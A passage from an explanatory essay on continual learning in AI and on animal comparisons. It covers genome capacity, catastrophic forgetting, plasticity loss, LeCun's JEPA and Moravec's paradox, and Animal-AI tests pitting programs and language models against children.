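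Patel questioned the comparison because evolution seems to pass on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, since the network picks up facts and also develops circuits that let it learn from examples in a prompt. He suspects that the facts hinder the network, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls the cognitive core.

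Karpathy acknowledges the shortfall. He says you can't just tell today's agents something and expect them to remember it, and guesses that fixing this and their other weaknesses will take about ten years. He and Sutton disagree mainly about whether a language model is a sensible place to begin.

### What fits in a genome

Zador (2019) had already argued in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch. Deer mice of different species dig different burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. His examples even include squirrels, which can leap from tree to tree within months of birth.

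Evolution favours inborn skills where possible. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, and a rival starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to breed. Learning helps when the surroundings vary. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but each individual has to find out where the fruit trees are.

The genome can't contain a complete plan of a large brain, however. Zador's estimate for a human being goes as follows:

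- The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the genome holds at most 6 × 10⁹ bits.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections.
- Naming the neuron at the far end of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ bits, or about 37.
- A full list of connections would therefore take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, even if the genome stored nothing else. (Zador rounds this up to six orders of magnitude.) The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. At 8.2 bits per connection, its list takes under 60,000 bits, which fits easily in its genome.

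So a mammal's genome must contain rules for wiring a brain, such as a pattern of cells to repeat many times. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial networks to study how such a short description can produce a large circuit that works with little or no learning. Wiring that follows a rule takes far fewer bits to describe than an arbitrary list of connections, so the genome's small size doesn't make the zebra's innate abilities mysterious.

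The arithmetic weakens Karpathy's comparison. The version of the language model Llama 3 with 70 billion weights takes up about 1.1 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits per weight, nearly 200 times the capacity of the human genome. Pretraining produces a finished network, whereas evolution produces rules for building one. Some of the brain's remaining detail must come from experience, though many connections may be random within the limits those rules set. Rat pups begin to form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, which suggests that the ability to make maps is inborn, but the content of the map depends on where they are.

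Zador's evidence therefore counts against the demand that AI learn everything from scratch, but not against the demand that it keep learning, because even a squirrel born with excellent instincts has to find out where this year's nuts are.

### Why new learning overwrites old

The obvious way to make a language model learn during use is to keep training it. However, when a network trains on something new, it often loses what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

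A unit with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at 0, and it is first trained on one example, where the input (1, 1) should give 1. Both weights have the same gradient, so they rise together to 0.5. The unit is then trained only on a second example, where (1, 0) should give 0. Only w₁ affects this output, so training lowers w₁ to 0. The output for the second example is now correct, but the output for the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

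Weights of 0 and 1 would satisfy both examples, and training approaches them if it keeps alternating between the examples. The forgetting here is caused by the order of training. *DYNA* (2026) describes two common remedies. Replay mixes some old examples in with the new ones, and elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Replay works well in small cases but requires keeping the old data, which for a language model could mean much of the internet.

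### Networks that stop being able to learn

Networks can also become worse at learning new things, whether or not they remember old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* study that Sutton co-wrote, measured this loss of plasticity in three settings.

In the first, a network learned to tell two kinds of ImageNet photograph apart, such as cats and houses, then did the same for thousands of other pairs, one after another. Each task had 1,200 training images and was no harder on average than the one before. The network's accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

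The second test added new image classes five at a time, while the network kept training on the old ones. At first the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes, so its earlier learning helped. After 40 classes it fell behind, and at 100 it was 5% less accurate.

The third used a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. When the friction of the floor changed every two million steps, the standard method got worse with each change. Even when the friction stayed the same, the robot improved for about three million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode.

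Many units in these networks had become dormant. A common kind of unit outputs 0 whenever its weighted sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every input, the gradient for the unit's weights is 0, so training can't make it active again.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing such units:

1. After each ordinary training step, it updates a usefulness score for every hidden unit, u ← 0.99u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum is over its outgoing weights.
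2. It leaves recently replaced units alone until they have had time to become useful.
3. Every so often it picks the unit with the lowest score among the rest.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to 0, so that the newcomer doesn't disturb what the network already does.
5. Gradient descent then finds a use for the unit, or its score stays low and it is soon replaced again.

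The method rarely replaces units. In the second test, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512, which was enough to remove the loss of plasticity. It also worked in the other two tests, though in the robot test a penalty on large weights helped a little.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Their first test doesn't quite support this, because a penalty on large weights, with no added randomness, kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Lasting learning also requires retaining earlier tasks. The photograph test scored the network on its current task, and the test with added classes kept the old pictures in training, so neither shows that their remedy, continual backpropagation, prevents forgetting.

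In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested whether language models also become worse at learning as they train. They trained small models, with 5 million to 314 million weights, on eight languages in rotation. After each round they trained a copy on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and threw the copy away. Learning other languages helped with Vietnamese at first, then began to hurt. The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese from the first round on, while one with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. Small models that trained on all the languages mixed together eventually got worse too, so sudden changes of task aren't the only cause.

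They fitted a formula to the point where the decline begins,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83,

where P is the number of weights, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary, and T counts blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model with a billion weights should start to lose plasticity after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 9 trillion. They conclude that scale alone can't solve the problem, because the onset grows more slowly than the model. But the formula would also put the onset for a 70-billion-weight model at about 60 trillion tokens, four times what Llama 3 trained on. That stretches the formula to a model over 200 times larger than any they tested, so it is only a rough guide. If it holds, large models have a long time to learn before this becomes their main difficulty.

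### Three places to put new knowledge

A language model can take in something new through its context (the text it is currently reading), an external store it can search, or its weights.

Language models currently learn new information best from context. Karpathy compares context to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. Patel calculates that Llama 3's weights have room for about 0.07 bits per token of training text, whereas each token in context takes up 320 kilobytes of temporary memory, about 35 million times as much. Most of that memory is probably redundant, so the figure exaggerates the gap in what the model retains, but the difference helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its context.

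Context is limited in size and disappears at the end of the session, while an external store lasts. *DYNA* keeps new information in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so learning can't damage them. However, the model must find the right entry each time, and storing more entries doesn't give it new skills. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) also freezes the weights, but trains small adjustments to the model's internal activity and shares them between similar tasks. It reports less forgetting than with strong existing methods.

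Learning by changing the weights is still unreliable. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a four-billion-weight model twenty invented facts one after another, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it is cooled below −10 °C. They then asked about the first nineteen. The model got 1% of the questions right when they had trained each fact by repeating the same statement, and 46% when they had used 24 varied examples per fact. The original model scored 91% when given the fact in the prompt, although under more lenient marking.

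How long a fact lasted depended little on how they taught it and much more on how they taught the later ones. After ten later facts taught in varied form, the model still answered 44% to 48% of questions about an earlier fact correctly, compared with 8% to 9% after ten repetitive ones. Even when the model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the original statement. The later training seems to have damaged the model's ability to use the facts more than its memory of them. Most of the facts contradicted ordinary knowledge, which makes this a harder test than learning a new colleague's name.

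Language models have had more success learning new skills. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both teacher and student. The teacher gets a question together with an expert's worked answer, and the student gets only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on text it would write anyway, its weights need to change less. One model trained this way learned to answer chemistry questions, then to use software tools, then to do medical reasoning, without getting worse at the earlier skills. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model lost each skill as it started learning the next. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar advantage when a model learns a coding task.

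Three skills are far fewer than a person learns over a working life, though, and the method doesn't transfer neatly to facts. O'Neill and colleagues tried this kind of distillation on their facts and got 27% to 31%, which was better than when the teacher wrote the practice answers but worse than plain training on varied examples.

### A fair count of an animal's data

People often add that animals need far less data. A child does hear far less language than a model reads. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, limits entrants to training on 100 million words, which its organisers chose as roughly the number a child has encountered by age 13. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much.

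The organisers reported that the best entries of 2023 beat models trained on trillions of words on some of the contest's tests, which cover grammar and simple understanding. In 2024 the winning design combined predicting the next word with filling in missing words. A network can evidently learn much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. But the models could go through the text many times, which no child does, and nobody has trained a strong general reasoner on 100 million words.

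Words are also only part of what a child takes in. Zador mentions a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. To match it, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year. But a child also learns by looking and listening throughout that year, and a text model gets none of this input. It isn't clear how much the extra input helps with language. In the 2024 contest, no entry trained on both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline.

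The child also inherits the results of evolution. Zador suggests that training a network corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. Evolution drew on the lives of quadrillions of animals, but counting all of that as the child's experience would be misleading, since at most 6 × 10⁹ bits of it reach her through the genome. Her ancestors' lives went into finding a good starting point, and she doesn't carry a record of them. Models also depend on earlier work, including decades of failed designs and the human effort behind every sentence they train on.

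The fair way to count examples depends on the question. If the question is what it takes to produce a capable learner from nothing, pretraining should be compared with evolution plus childhood, and animals aren't obviously more efficient by that measure. Only the new examples should count when the question is how quickly a capable learner picks up one more thing. A squirrel that solves a new bird feeder in an afternoon does well on this second measure, and so does a model with a worked example in its prompt, though the model loses the lesson when the session ends. A model that has to store the lesson in its weights needs many more examples than either.

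### Sutton and Javed in 2026

Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), they are less opposed to prior knowledge than Sutton was the year before. Sutton now says that prior knowledge and learning should work together, and estimates that fluent language makes up a fifth to a quarter of intelligence. Javed is happy with any amount of pretraining, but objects that developers don't let the model learn afterwards.

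He accepts that there are exceptions. The programming tool Cursor updates some of its models using data on what users do. But it pools data from a great many people before each update, so nobody can teach their own copy something particular that way. The pooling is needed because training on one example at a time would damage the model's existing knowledge.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two changes. The first is to replace gradient descent's single step size with a separate one for each weight, which the network learns as it goes. Most step sizes would become tiny, which would protect old knowledge, while a few weights stayed free to change. The second is to continually supply fresh units, as in the 2024 study. Javed thinks one can't add these methods to an existing language model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning.

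The idea is reasonable, but they say only that they hope to achieve the combination in the next couple of years, and they have a company to promote. It would also be expensive for anyone else to check, because it requires training a new foundation model from scratch. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that existing models can be improved without starting again, at least for a handful of skills.

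### A limit of present practice

Brains are neural networks and they keep learning throughout life, so no barrier to lifelong learning can apply to all neural networks. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. There is also no good evidence of a learnability barrier for artificial networks trained by gradient descent. Dohare and colleagues state that loss of plasticity is not intrinsic to deep learning. Forgetting depends heavily on what the network trains on and in what order.

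A model with frozen weights and a context of fixed length can hold only a limited amount of information, so it can't go on learning indefinitely. An external store removes that limit in principle, but the model may not use the stored information well.

The shortfall is therefore real, and it comes from current training practice. Developers train a model in one phase and then freeze it for use, partly because they lack a reliable way to update it and partly because freezing keeps the model the same as the one they tested. Sutton himself says that people correct a language model's knowledge after pretraining and that freezing keeps it correct. He also warns that an agent that learns from everything it encounters could be corrupted by what it learns.

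It is less certain that models need to be able to learn in their weights during use. The time horizons that METR measured grew many times over without this ability, so a great deal of useful work doesn't depend on it. Sutton's big world hypothesis is more persuasive for a job that lasts years, where much of what matters is specific to one office or family and nobody has written it down. One could test this by giving two copies of a model the same job for a year, letting one update its weights and the other only keep notes, and comparing how well they do.

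## Cats, robots and tests built for animals

Sutton uses the squirrel to argue that AI should keep learning, while Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, uses the house cat to argue that language models don't understand the physical world. LeCun's argument is easier to test than Sutton's because psychologists have long designed experiments on what animals know about objects and space.

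### LeCun's cat

Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes LeCun's version of the argument from February 2024. A cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 × 10¹² in total. GPT-4 reportedly consisted of eight models with 220 billion weights each, or about 1.8 × 10¹² in total. LeCun therefore considered the largest language models about the size of a cat's brain, and asked why they weren't as smart as a cat. He said a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some degree.

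A weight does much less than a real connection between neurons, so the two totals aren't really comparable. But LeCun doesn't need them to be, because his explanation is about what the models learn from. He says, as Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* reports, that language is relatively simple. It consists of discrete symbols with strong statistical regularities, whereas the physical world is continuous and messy. That is why models can pass the bar exam while nobody has a domestic robot as good as a cat. Clark (2024), in *This AI Pioneer Thinks AI Is Dumber Than a Cat*, quotes his view that the models' fluency fools us into thinking they reason. (His separate argument, that errors multiply over a long answer, fared badly in the million-move Tower of Hanoi.)

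LeCun, who helped to develop modern neural networks, limits his barrier claim to systems that learn by predicting tokens. When Gamble asked him in *AI for the Real World* whether such models would lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no". In January 2026 he told the New York Times that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to an NYU summary (2026).

### Prediction without pixels

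He proposes instead a network that predicts what will happen, but not in words or pixels. If a camera films a cup sliding off a garden table under a tree, the cup's fall is predictable but the flutter of each leaf is not. A network that has to predict every pixel wastes most of its computation on the leaves.

In LeCun's design, a joint-embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, an encoder E turns a stretch of video into a list of numbers. A predictor P then tries to work out the numbers for a missing stretch y from those for the visible stretch x. Training reduces the distance

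|P(E(x)) − E(y)|.

Because E is also learned, it can leave out unpredictable details. But it could also make the distance zero by mapping every video to the same numbers, so the training method has to prevent that.

Such a network can help a robot plan if P also learns how the robot's actions change the numbers. The program tries many sequences of actions in the model and chooses the one whose predicted outcome is closest to E(goal), where the goal is a picture of the finished task.

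Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, in June 2025. It learned from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of video of robot arms. Meta reported that robot arms using it succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in places new to the model. That is impressive for so little robot data, though a cat can do far more than pick up objects from a table. The result shows that the method works to some extent, but it isn't evidence that token prediction can't work. LeCun now has a commercial stake in the question because he has founded AMI Labs, a company to build world models.

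### Moravec's paradox

LeCun's contrast between the bar exam and the domestic robot is a version of Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution, since our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and very little time on abstract reasoning. Seeing feels easy because we do it so well that we don't notice the work involved.

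Programmers had trouble with tasks like catching a ball because nobody can write down the rules for them. A network can learn without the rules, but it needs examples. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, point out that the internet supplies text for free, while somebody has to collect or simulate data on robots' movements at considerable cost.

They contrast transformers with the honeybee, which finds its way over several kilometres with probably under half a billion synapses. It can navigate well after twenty minutes of structured flight around the hive. They attribute this efficiency to specialised parts of the brain. One, for example, processes the pattern of polarised light in the sky and passes the result to a ring of neurons that tracks which way the bee is facing. A transformer's parts are not specialised in this way before training.

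The bee is good evidence that navigation doesn't require billions of weights. Marshall and Barron also claim that transformers give only a "facsimile" of autonomy, with no reasoning behind their choices, but the comparison with the bee doesn't establish this. They concede that evolution "pre-trained" the bee on a planetary scale, so counting only its twenty minutes is no fairer than counting only the zebra's first few. Marshall works for Opteran Technologies, which develops robot software based on insect brains.

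Results from 2026 suggest the paradox still partly holds. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes BuilderBench, in which a simulated robot must build structures from blocks. Agents based on some of the strongest language models of March 2026 struggled with the hard tasks. The researchers suspect the main problem is that the agents explore too little, trying too few actions and ideas.

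*CogGym* (2026) gave 50 language models the same trials as people in 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning. It found that models had improved much more slowly on these experiments than in mathematics and coding. The best models' answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's answers on text experiments and 43% on video, whereas the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for over 90% of the variation in the other half's. However, these percentages measure resemblance to people, so a model would lose marks for avoiding a common human mistake.

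Results on tests taken from animal research have changed faster. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, presented at a 2025 conference, found that models scored near chance on several classic tests of animal cognition. In April, Bugaud (2026) tested models on CheeseBench, a set of rodent experiments that he turned into text diagrams. Models with openly available weights did much worse than rodents, but the leading commercial models matched them. Bugaud concludes that the shortfall isn't a fundamental limit of the architecture. The two sets of tests differ, so their results don't establish a trend, and a text diagram of a maze doesn't require the seeing and moving that Moravec had in mind. Still, his paradox now looks more like a description of which abilities are hard to acquire than of any barrier.

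### A psychology laboratory in a video game

The Animal-AI environment keeps more of the physical problem. It simulates an arena, 40 units square, in which a program controls a ball-shaped agent one unit wide and receives images from the agent's viewpoint. Researchers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks to recreate experiments from animal psychology. The environment has 300 tests with three variants each, arranged in ten levels.

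In one test, the agent sees a green ball, which stands for food, straight ahead behind a transparent wall. The score starts at 0 and falls steadily to -1 at the time limit. Touching the ball adds points and ends the test, so an agent that takes 40% of the time to reach a ball worth one point scores 0.6. The wall blocks the direct path, so to pass, the agent has to turn away from the ball and go around the wall to reach it. Psychologists give animals similar tests, such as food in a clear tube that is open only at the ends.

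In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, developers knew which objects could appear but had not seen the tests. More than 60 programs entered, most of them trained by reinforcement learning. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of these programs with 52 children aged six to ten on 40 of the tests, four from each level. It excluded any child or program that had failed at least half of the simplest tests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children averaged 0.61 and the programs 0.34.

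The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen program outscored a randomly chosen child at each level, counting a tie as half.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Chance that the program did better |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| 2. Preferences | Choose the better of several rewards | 43% |
| 3. Static obstacles | Get around or over walls and ramps | 3% |
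| 4. Avoidance | Keep out of harmful zones | 17% |
| 5. Spatial reasoning | Infer where food is from where it isn't | 13% |
| 6. Generalisation | Ignore new colours and shapes | 10% |
| 7. Internal modelling | Carry on when the lights go out | 19% |
| 8. Object permanence | Find food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| 9. Numerosity | Choose the larger number of rewards | 14% |
| 10. Causal reasoning | Use objects as tools | 25% |

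The differences were statistically significant at every level except the first two. The two best programs drove into the transparent wall and kept pushing. They had probably learned to head for green pixels, which works well in an open arena.

Other results also suggest shortcuts. The competition's winner, Trrrrr, solved a maze in which it faced the point of a Y-shaped fence with food inside, but failed when it and the food swapped places. Its developers had rewarded it for vertical speed so that it would climb ramps, and in one test it circled on a ramp when it should have been looking for hidden food. Of two tests that required waiting for a better reward, Trrrrr passed only one and the runner-up, ironbar, passed only the other, so neither seems to have had a general ability to wait.

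Later work shows how much of the difficulty lies in basic control and vision. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) trained Dreamer-v3, a newer learning algorithm, on one variant of every test, but it would still have come 25th of 64. A short hand-written program that headed for visible food would have come 27th, ahead of more than half the entries, though it had the advantage of sensors that detect objects directly, so it didn't have to interpret images.

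### Language models in the arena

In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave the same 40 tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. A model received an image, could write down its reasoning, and wrote short commands, such as "Go" with a distance or "Turn" with an angle. It then received a new image.

The models passed some tests at the first two levels and an occasional one at levels 5, 6 and 8. The children did better at every level, and no model ever beat the ten best competition entries. The children had watched a two-minute video before playing, so Mecattaf and colleagues also gave the models a worked example with pictures. This made little difference overall on the three easiest levels, though it raised GPT-4o's score at level 3 to the lower part of the children's range.

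The models had several disadvantages. They received only one image per set of commands, so a model that turned halfway round might not see a ball it had turned past. They could give at most 30 sets of commands per test, while children were limited only by time. Children could improve over the 40 tests, but the models started each one afresh. They were also told not to turn by less than 25 degrees. An agent that is 10 degrees off course will pass about 2.6 units from the centre of a ball 15 units away, and the models often missed narrowly. They could correct their aim by combining larger turns, but that used up commands.

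Mecattaf and colleagues therefore say only that language models "may" lack physical common sense that children have. The caution is justified, and the three models are also two years old.

### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone urged researchers who compare people with machines to separate competence from performance. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does in a particular test. Failing a test shows a lack of competence only if nothing else about the test could have caused the failure.

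For example, the children on average failed two tests in which they had to use a hook to pull food out of a danger zone, although human infants can pull in an object with a string at about 42 weeks. These failures don't show that the children had lost the ability, because the game made pulling difficult. It has no "pull" command, so they had to push the hook with their backs to the food or reverse into it, and the hook was too big to see all at once.

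The distinction can also become an excuse, since any failure can be blamed on the test. To prevent this, researchers can change the suspected obstacle and see whether the failure goes away. In Bugaud's experiments, one model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending only on the interface settings, so he treats his results as measurements of model and interface together. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) built this kind of check into *Claude plays robotics*, in which language models controlled several robot bodies, including a real four-legged one, through commands ranging from direct motor control to much more general instructions. A model that can direct a robot to the right place but can't make its legs work has a different problem from one that can't identify where to go. In *INTUIT*, Prunty, O'Flynn and colleagues removed the controls and asked people and four OpenAI models questions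 about short stories. People generally did better there too, so clumsy controls can't fully explain the failures of models from that period.

Comparisons can also be unfair because they overrate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of bending a piece of wire into a hook, which seems simple but which children don't reliably think of until they are eight to ten years old. Even some adults needlessly steer food away from a trap on top of a tube, where the food couldn't fall in.

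The remedy is to test people on the same task. Each of the 40 tests was solved by at least six of the 52 children, so none was beyond human ability. But the average child failed all four tool tests, so a program that also fails them does no worse on those tests than a typical child.

In 2009, Emma Whitt and colleagues found that cats would pull a single string to get food, but when there were two strings and only one led to food, no cat reliably chose the right one. The test covers a small part of what cats do, and the cats may have been able to solve it without showing that they could. Still, anyone who says that a machine understands the physical world less well than a cat needs to say which tasks they mean and how well real cats do on them.

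### Against a single ladder

LeCun's comparison suggests that intelligence is a ladder, and that AI has to reach a cat's level before it can reach ours. Barton and Barrett argue in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that no such ladder exists even among animals. Psychologists often speak of "higher" or "advanced" cognition, but biologists don't speak of higher locomotion or sophisticated metabolism. Some researchers call crows "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether people are wingless crows. The abilities considered higher, such as planning and reasoning, are ones we already know humans have.

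Barton and Barrett's deeper objection is that the brain has no clear boundary between thinking and the work of sensing and moving. Areas of the human cortex that process vision, for example, also take part in working memory and in handling numbers. On the usual view, eyes and limbs handle input and output while a separate, general-purpose mind does the thinking. If they are right that no such separation exists, an animal's abilities evolved together with its body and way of life, and researchers can't measure its intelligence separately from its body.

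This conflicts with Firestone's advice, which assumes that there is a competence to find once the obstacles are gone. Evidence from machines partly supports each side. Bugaud's results show how much a score can depend on the interface, which serves roughly as a body. But if a program finds hidden food whether it steers with arrow keys, written commands or legs, it seems reasonable to credit the program, rather than any one interface, with the ability to keep track of hidden objects. Researchers can test this with *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a version of the environment that replaces the rolling ball with an agent that has limbs.

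Moravec's paradox is also less surprising without the assumption that all minds acquire abilities in the same order. Checkers is hard and walking is easy only for creatures like us, and there is no reason why machines with a different history should learn the two in our order. A language model that can prove theorems but can't clear a table therefore hasn't missed a necessary stage of development.

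LeCun's question about the domestic robot is still meaningful, because it is about a specific task. Building a robot that could reliably tidy an unfamiliar kitchen would settle the question, even if the robot were bad at catching mice.
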